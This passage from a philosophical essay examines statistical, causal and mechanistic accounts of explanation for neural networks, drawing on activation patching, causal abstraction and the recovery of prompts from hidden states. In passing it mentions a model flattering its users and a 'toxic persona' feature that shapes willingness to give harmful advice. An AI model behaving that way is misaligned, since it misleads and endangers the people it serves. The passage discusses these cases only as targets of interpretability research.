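In the network with two features, the ratio of initial strengths can replace the seed in the deduction. The deduction then covers every seed that gives the same ratio, and it shows how a different ratio would have changed the result. An informative explanation of a BERT run would need a similar replacement for the seed, perhaps a property of the weights soon after training starts. The full list of weights at that point would not be informative, because it is as hard to interpret as the seed.

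### Can the probabilities be derived instead?

Even if nobody can predict what a particular run will produce, it may be possible to say how probable each result is. Erasmus and colleagues use Hempel's inductive-statistical model to explain the accuracy of the mammogram classifier. They cite details of its training as statistical laws and the nature of the training images as empirical information. On this model, these explain the accuracy if together they make accurate outputs probable.

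Páez replies that it is "not clear at all" how details of training could be statistical laws. Such a law has the form p(P|Q) = r, meaning that a proportion r of the cases that are Q are also P, but Erasmus and colleagues never state one. He adds that they have changed the explanandum from individual facts, which Hempel wanted to explain, to an accuracy rate. The accuracy rate cannot explain single outputs either. We know from testing that a network is reliable, and saying that it probably recognised a cat correctly adds nothing to that knowledge.

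Páez is right that the law is missing, but McCoy's experiment suggests how to state one. If the 100 seeds are a random sample, one more run is as likely as any of the others to be the lowest or highest of the 101, so it has about a 2 in 101 chance of falling outside the existing range. If someone fine-tunes BERT on these data in this way, the network therefore has about a 98% chance of scoring between 83.6% and 84.8%. This statistical premise about training has a high r, and it makes a fact about one network probable. But it only summarises past runs until somebody derives it from something more general. For the swapped sentences, the same reasoning gives a 98% chance of a score between 0% and 66.2%, which is nearly useless.

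Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity is also a problem, because the seed is usually part of the available knowledge. The seed and the program together entail the result, so the probability should be 1 or 0. We can keep the 98% only if we don't count a fact as available when deriving it would take a complete training run. Hempel didn't design the requirement for cases where people have all the premises but haven't done the calculation.

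Hempel also required the probability to be high, and Erasmus and colleagues seem inconsistent about this requirement. They write that a mutated gene could not explain a patient's cancer if it made cancer less probable. Later they say that a low probability makes an explanation less successful but does not make the event less explainable.

Peter Railton removed the requirement in 1978. His example was the radioactive decay of an atomic nucleus. One deduces from quantum theory that any nucleus of a given type has a certain probability of decaying within a given period, and hence that this nucleus had that probability. One then adds separately that it did decay. The conclusion of the deduction is the probability, which can be as low as one likes.

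Railton's account requires real chance in the world, and an ordinary training run has none once the seed is given. The 98% is a proportion of seeds. If somebody drew the seed from a physical source of randomness, such as electronic noise, one could state the draw's chance of giving a network that uses syntax and add that it did, but the chance would still lie only in the draw.

We can sometimes deduce such proportions without any runs. If the initial strengths of the two features are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, a1 is larger than a2 in exactly half of the draws, so half of the networks will depend more on grammar than on word overlap. Hempel would have called this derivation deductive-statistical. It explains how common a result is, but not why a particular network has it.

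### Dividing cases by what is relevant

In Salmon's statistical relevance model, we explain an event by dividing similar cases into groups in which the event has different probabilities, and identifying the group this case belongs to. We must keep dividing until no further factor would change the probability within a group. The probability need not be high, and factors such as hexing are left out because they don't change it. In Zhao's experiments, network size is relevant because the proportion of successful seeds varies with it. But the seed is also relevant, and dividing the runs by seed leaves groups in which success has a probability of 1 or 0.

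Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, applies Salmon's idea to what a network does with its inputs. He proves that Salmon's fully divided groups are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic summarises the data without losing anything relevant, and it is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. To estimate a coin's bias from ten tosses, for example, we need the number of heads but not the order of the tosses.

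If the task is to tell whether exactly one of 20 bits is 1, the million or so possible inputs fall into only two relevant groups, those with exactly one 1 and all the others. Even if a tenth of the labels in the data were wrong at random, the probability of an input's label would depend only on its group.

The link to neural networks is the Information Bottleneck method. According to this theory, training leads a hidden layer T to discard information about the input X while keeping information about the label Y. The layer approximately minimises

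I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how much the label matters. Räz calls the resulting explanations "general, mathematical, and subcausal".

This gives a clear sense in which a network has found what matters, without requiring a law of the kind Páez demands. But it depends on whether training compresses inputs this way. In 2018, Andrew Saxe and another group of colleagues found a distinct compression phase in networks with tanh units, but generally not in networks with ReLU units, which could still generalise well.

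Statistical relevance also depends on the data. If grammar and word overlap always agree in a set of sentences, dividing them by either gives the same groups. Räz's account could explain why a network learns to make this division, but not why one run of BERT made it by syntax and another by counting shared words.

### Limits of principle and limits of practice

None of this shows that some result of training is impossible in principle to deduce. On a deterministic computer, rerunning the training from a complete record of the set-up always yields the same result. But a result that varies between seeds cannot be deduced, even in principle, from premises that leave out the seed and everything that depends on it. More computing power or a better theory of learning would not change this.

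The cost of training limits how precisely researchers can estimate the proportion of seeds that lead to a given result. An estimate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to about 400 training runs. Researchers can afford this for BERT but not for the largest language models, so in practice companies know the behaviour of the one network they trained and little about the networks that other seeds would have produced.

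No one knows whether shorter derivations exist. A proof of irreducibility would rule out a shortcut to the exact weights, but people usually want to explain a behaviour, such as why a model uses syntax or flatters its users. A less detailed description of the early weights might be enough to derive that behaviour, just as the ratio of initial strengths is enough in the network with two features. Finding such a description requires knowing which differences inside a network affect its behaviour.

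## Do causal and mechanistic accounts of explanation fit neural networks better?

Researchers can test whether part of a network affects its behaviour by changing that part and running the network again. Such experiments are central to causal accounts of explanation, which philosophers developed partly in response to counterexamples to deductive-nomological (DN) explanation, such as the flagpole and the hexed salt. Both problems recur in full-sized networks. But some philosophers deny that a network contains any causes, and recent results suggest that causal methods can support too many explanations of the same behaviour.

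### Deducing the prompt from the hidden states

In the XOR network, deducing one input from the output required knowing the other input. In a language model, the prompt can be deduced from the activations without already knowing part of it. Each layer produces a hidden state, a list of activations, for every token in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts almost never produce the same final-layer hidden state at the last token.

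Nikolaou and colleagues' proof treats the difference between the two states as a smooth function of the weights, of a kind that is zero either for all weights or only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it, like a dart thrown at random and a given line. They show that some weights do separate the two prompts, which rules out the first possibility, and that gradient descent doesn't push the weights into the thin set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

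They also wrote a program that recovers a prompt from one layer's hidden states at every position in the prompt. It tries different tokens in the first position until the computed state matches the recorded one, then repeats this for each later position. With 50,000 possible tokens, recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of that length.

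Recovering the prompt amounts to deducing it from the hidden states, the weights and the law about computers. This deduction meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions as well as a forward pass does. But the hidden states don't explain why the user typed that prompt.

The deduction has limits, partly because the theorem assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. GPT-2 small, for example, has 768 activations in each hidden state. If each activation takes 16 bits, there are fewer possible states than prompts of the maximum length, so some prompts must share a final state. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only if we know that the input was ordinary text. An arbitrary list of numbers, fed in place of the encoded tokens, might produce nearly the same output. These limits restrict which prompts one can deduce, but they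 don't make the successful deductions explanatory.

Training has the same problem of direction. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that people can often work out from a trained model what data it learned from. The data help explain the weights, but inferring the data from the weights doesn't explain why anyone chose those data.

### Weights that make no difference

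A deduction from the full list of weights also includes many irrelevant premises, like the hex in the salt example. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which researchers removed weights from trained networks. These suggest that only a fraction of the units and connections are critical to performance.

Whether a weight is relevant depends on the explanandum. Suppose that removing a weight changes the probability of the next token from 0.612 to 0.611. The weight is relevant to explaining the exact probability, but not to explaining why this token was the most probable.

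Two parts may also be dispensable separately but not together. Suppose we add an exact copy of h2 to the XOR network and call it h3, so that the output is h1 − 2h2 − 2h3, and we count any output above 0.5 as 1. The network still computes "exclusive or", even if we remove either h2 or h3. If we remove both, it returns 2 for the input (1,1), which is wrong. Testing h2 and h3 separately would therefore suggest that neither matters.

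### Three causal accounts

James Woodward defines causes by what happens when someone changes things. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. Buijsman quotes Woodward's four conditions for an intervention, which in plain terms are:

1. It changes X.
2. It sets X by itself, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. It affects Y only through X.
4. It is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that bypasses X.

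Raising a flagpole lengthens its shadow, but changing the shadow by tilting the ground doesn't change the pole, so the pole is a cause of the shadow and not the reverse. Hexing salt doesn't change whether it dissolves, so the hex isn't a cause of the dissolving. An engineer can also intervene on a language model by overwriting its hidden states during a run while leaving the prompt unchanged.

For Woodward, an explanation shows how an outcome would have differed if some factor X had been different. In a network, X could be a word in the prompt or an activation. If the question is why training produced a behaviour, X could be the training data. Buijsman gives the example of face recognition systems that were far less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers attributed this to training data of mainly light-skinned faces, and making the data more representative significantly reduced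 the gap.

In Salmon's causal-mechanical account, from 1984, we explain an event by showing which physical processes and interactions led to it. A causal process can carry a mark, or its own structure, continuously through space and time, as a rolling ball can carry a scratch but a moving shadow can't. Processes interact when they meet and change one another, as colliding particles do. In a computer, the obvious candidates for causal processes are electrical signals in the chips. Erasmus and colleagues instead count the operations of a network's layers as causal processes, and the signals between its units as interactions.

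The "new mechanists", including Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, explain a phenomenon by describing the entities and activities that regularly produce it. A biologist, for instance, explains protein synthesis by describing how ribosomes and messenger RNA interact. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies this account to image classifiers. The entities are units, filters and layers, and the activities are the operations they perform to turn an image into a probability for each label.

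In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied units that respond to curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The researchers traced the connections to these units back through five layers and about 50,000 weights. Early units detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines, and the last ones combine lines into curves. To check whether the units responded only to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves and found that colour and filling made no difference. One researcher then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded much like the original.

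None of these accounts requires an exceptionless law, so the lack of strict laws of deep learning is less of a problem for them.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is a common way to intervene inside a network. A researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. The original XOR network, with output h1 − 2h2, shows how this works:

1. For the input (1,1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 0.
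2. For the input (1,0), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the output is 1.
3. Run the network on (1,1) again, but replace h2 with the 0 from the second run. The output is now 2.

Changing h2 alone raised the output from 0 to 2, which confirms that h2 cancels the count when both inputs are 1. But the combination h1 = 2 and h2 = 0 never occurs when the inputs are 0 or 1. Patching can put a network into states it would not otherwise reach, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to ordinary runs.

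Kevin Wang and colleagues used a refined version of this method on GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". They measured the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable. The method had five steps:

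1. Run the model on the prompt and record the output of every attention head.
2. Do the same for a version of the prompt in which no name occurs twice.
3. Run the original prompt again with one head's output replaced by its output from step 2. Hold the other heads at their recorded values, so that the change can't act through them.
4. Measure how much the difference in scores changes, and repeat this for each of the 144 heads.
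5. For the heads with the largest effects, use the same method to find which earlier heads influence them.

Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this information to direct attention away from "John". A third group, the "name movers", then copies the name that still receives attention. The circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average, the difference in scores was still 3.10, or 87% of the original.

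Removing the three main name movers lowered the difference by only about 5%, because other heads compensated. A researcher who had tried only this would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Interventionists deal with such backups by holding them fixed while changing the suspected cause, as in step 3.

Patching a single prompt helps explain the model's output on that prompt, and averaging over many prompts supports a claim about how the model generally behaves on prompts of this type. Neither explains why training produced the circuit, because that would require intervening on the training set-up.

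### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends this test from single parts to a whole algorithm. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) summarises a definition in which an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if its variables correspond to separate groups of units, and interventions on the variables correspond systematically to interventions on the units.

One algorithm for "exclusive or" uses two variables. "Any" is true if at least one input is 1, and "both" is true if both are. The algorithm returns 1 if "any" is true and "both" is false. In the XOR network, h1 above zero can stand for "any" and h2 above zero for "both", and an output above 0.5 again counts as 1. If we run the algorithm on (1,1) but take the value of "both" from (1,0), it returns 1. The corresponding patch of h2 made the network return 2, which also counts as 1. The algorithm and the network agree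 on every other swap as well, so their rate of agreement, which researchers call interchange intervention accuracy, is 100%.

A table of the four outputs also predicts what the network returns, but nothing in it corresponds to h2. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too.

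They also adopt three criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and patching the activations must be able to make the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. With these criteria, experiments can test some bridge principles, such as "h2 is above zero when both inputs are 1", but they can't settle what counts as deception.

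### Are there causes inside a network?

Páez calls causal talk about networks "purely analogical". He argues that numbers, not physical quantities, pass from unit to unit, so nothing carries a mark in Salmon's sense. He accepts that the hardware contains real causes but denies that anyone could match them to the network's mathematical operations. He also cites Juan Durán's argument that each run of a program uses different physical elements.

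Páez exaggerates the difficulty of matching activations to physical states. A computer stores an activation as a physical state of its memory, and engineers design processors so that these states change in step with the arithmetic. Storage locations may differ between runs, but biologists can explain protein synthesis even though different molecules take part each time. If someone overwrites the stored value of h2, the computer displays a different result, wherever the value was stored. The stored value is therefore a cause by Woodward's definition, and Páez himself considers an account like Woodward's more natural for networks than Salmon's. Rabiza similarly treats units as mathematical abstractions of hardware components, but assumes this without arguing for it.

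Buijsman also thinks that, strictly speaking, networks contain no causes, but he does not reject Woodward's framework. He argues that software is an abstract object, because we can't identify a program with any of the machines that run it, and that researchers in explainable AI want to understand the mathematical function the program approximates. The output still depends on the input and the weights, and the function depends on the training data. Buijsman replaces causation with dependence in Woodward's four conditions and finds that changes to a network can meet them.

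This leaves Buijsman with the flagpole problem, since mathematical dependence can run in both directions. Some philosophers reply that the backward direction is indeterminate, because many different changes to the input could produce the same change in the output. Buijsman rejects this reply, since existing tools can find the single nearest input that would have produced a given output. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also counts against the reply, because it shows that a hidden state usually fits only one prompt. Buijsman's own solution is that any machine must read the input before it computes the output, and uses the earlier value to determine the later one. This gives the right direction, but he acknowledges that it relies on causation in the machines.

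Buijsman is more convincing about facts that hold for every possible network. One of his examples is a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues about conflicting definitions of fairness. In a simplified version, a share b of a group has a disease, and a classifier flags a share t of the people who have it and a share f of those who don't. It flags b × t + (1 − b) × f of the group. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, it flags 50% of a group in which half the people are ill, but 26% of a group in which a fifth are. If two groups differ in b, a classifier with the same t and f for both can flag them at the same rate only if t equals f, in which case a flag gives no information about whether someone is ill.

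This explains why no choice of weights satisfies all three demands for fairness. The explanation is deductive but uses no empirical law, so it isn't a DN explanation. It also doesn't describe how any network came to violate one of the demands. But a computer displaying a diagnosis is a physical event, so it has causes. So whether an explanation of a network is mathematical or causal depends on what it explains.

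In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley objects to causal accounts for a different reason, which is that nobody can intervene "surgically" on one unit of a deep network. Grimsley argues that the network has too many connections for one unit's value to be disentangled from the values of all the others. The paper also discusses experiments on attention weights, which some researchers had used to show which words mattered to a model. In one experiment, researchers scrambled these weights so that different words seemed important, but the model's output stayed the same. Grimsley accepts that surgical intervention is possible on attention weights, but not on the rest of the network.

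Patching shows that this is wrong. A program can overwrite one activation and leave everything else unchanged until later layers use the new value. Those later changes don't violate Woodward's conditions, because they happen through the patched unit. Kästner and Crook write that researchers can perform any conceivable experiment on a network "with arbitrary precision", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree. Grimsley also argues that nobody can establish causal relationships in a system whose inner workings are unknown, but people discover those workings through experiments.

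A weaker version of the objection is harder to answer. It is easy to make an intervention surgical at the level of activations, but harder at the level of traits. For example, strengthening a "toxic persona" feature may alter a model's tone as well as its willingness to give harmful advice, and later answers may depend on either.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the standard tests of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate, including one with two hidden layers of three units that computes "exclusive or" perfectly. They found the following:

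- Several different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations in terms of logical steps.
- More than one algorithm passed the interchange test with 100% accuracy.
- The same algorithm matched different parts of the network equally well.

The XOR network with the extra unit h3 shows how the first of these can happen. The circuits {h1, h2} and {h1, h3} each compute XOR perfectly, so we can say without contradiction that each is sufficient for the behaviour. But a researcher who found {h1, h2} might easily say that the network uses h2 and not h3, which is false.

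Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Most use a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the maps can be arbitrarily powerful. Even using language models with random, untrained weights, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that picks the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John.

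One of their assumptions is that different inputs lead to different hidden states. If so, a powerful enough map can work out the input from the hidden state and then calculate whatever variable the algorithm requires, even if the network itself never calculates it. The XOR network violates this assumption, because h1 is 1 and h2 is 0 for both (1,0) and (0,1). No map from these two units could therefore calculate a variable that is true only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. But the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that language models usually satisfy the assumption.

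Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an additional assumption about how networks encode information. If researchers assume that networks encode features linearly, a successful linear map is informative again, but the explanation then depends on an assumption that may be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would also count a complicated map against an explanation, since they remark that a very complex abstraction seems pointless when the network itself is already a causal model. Untrained networks are also a useful check, because a map that works equally well on random weights is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

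Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. For those who insist on uniqueness, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria or several different tests for each explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single underlying explanation, which consists of its own computations on what it has learned to represent. The computations in a given forward pass are unique, but the experiments by Méloux and colleagues show that several simplified descriptions can fit them. Researchers therefore can't conclude from passed tests alone that a description is the only correct one.

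### Deduction without the irrelevant parts

Some accounts combine causation with deduction. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens starts from a deduction much like Hempel's, except that its steps must follow the way the causes produced the event. He then removes or weakens premises as long as the event still follows from the rest. The premises that remain state what made a difference to the event.

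Consider why the XOR network returned 1 for the input (1,0). The full deduction includes both inputs, all the weights and constants, and the law about computers. We can shorten it in three steps:

1. Remove the weight of −2 on h2. Since h2 is 0, the output is 1 whatever this weight is.
2. Replace "the constant in h2 is −1" with "the constant in h2 is −1 or lower". In either case h2 is 0.
3. Replace "x1 is 1 and x2 is 0" with "exactly one input is 1". The sum of the inputs is still 1.

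The shorter argument applies to more inputs and more networks than the original, and is still a deduction from a law. The same method removes the hex from the explanation of why the salt dissolves. It also excludes the recovery of a prompt from hidden states, but for a different reason, since that deduction runs from effects to causes.

Strevens limits how far premises can be weakened by requiring them to describe a single kind of causal process. Without this limit, one could weaken the premise that gives the counting network's weights to "either these weights or those of the difference network", and the conclusion would still follow.

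Removing a premise from a deduction is harder than removing a unit from a circuit. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages, which shows that the circuit mostly works with those particular values. To drop the premises about those heads from a deduction, one would have to prove that the model prefers "Mary" whatever the heads do, and this may be false. For a large network, such a proof would take a lot of computation, as do other proofs about all possible inputs or activations. Patching can indicate which premises are worth trying to remove, but it doesn't prove that the conclusion follows without them.

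Ayonrinde and Jaburi give laws a smaller role. In their definition, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability must be about the model rather than the software around it, refer to real things inside the model, trace a causal chain without gaps, and make testable predictions. It need not cite a law, but they count "nomologicity", the appeal to general laws or universal principles, as a virtue that makes one of two otherwise equal explanations better.

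Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that current work on circuits largely lacks this virtue, because there are often no general principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. They compare researchers who catalogue a model's features to a biologist who names all the beetles in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved. The circuit in GPT-2 small explains how that model picks the right name, but by itself gives no reason to expect a similar circuit in another model. They hope that theories of how networks learn will supply the missing principles.

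However, their requirement that explanations refer to real things inside the model can exclude explanations that predict training well. They suggest that Varma and colleagues' account of grokking may fail this requirement because it relies on a hypothetical measure of each circuit's efficiency, even though experiments confirmed the account's predictions.
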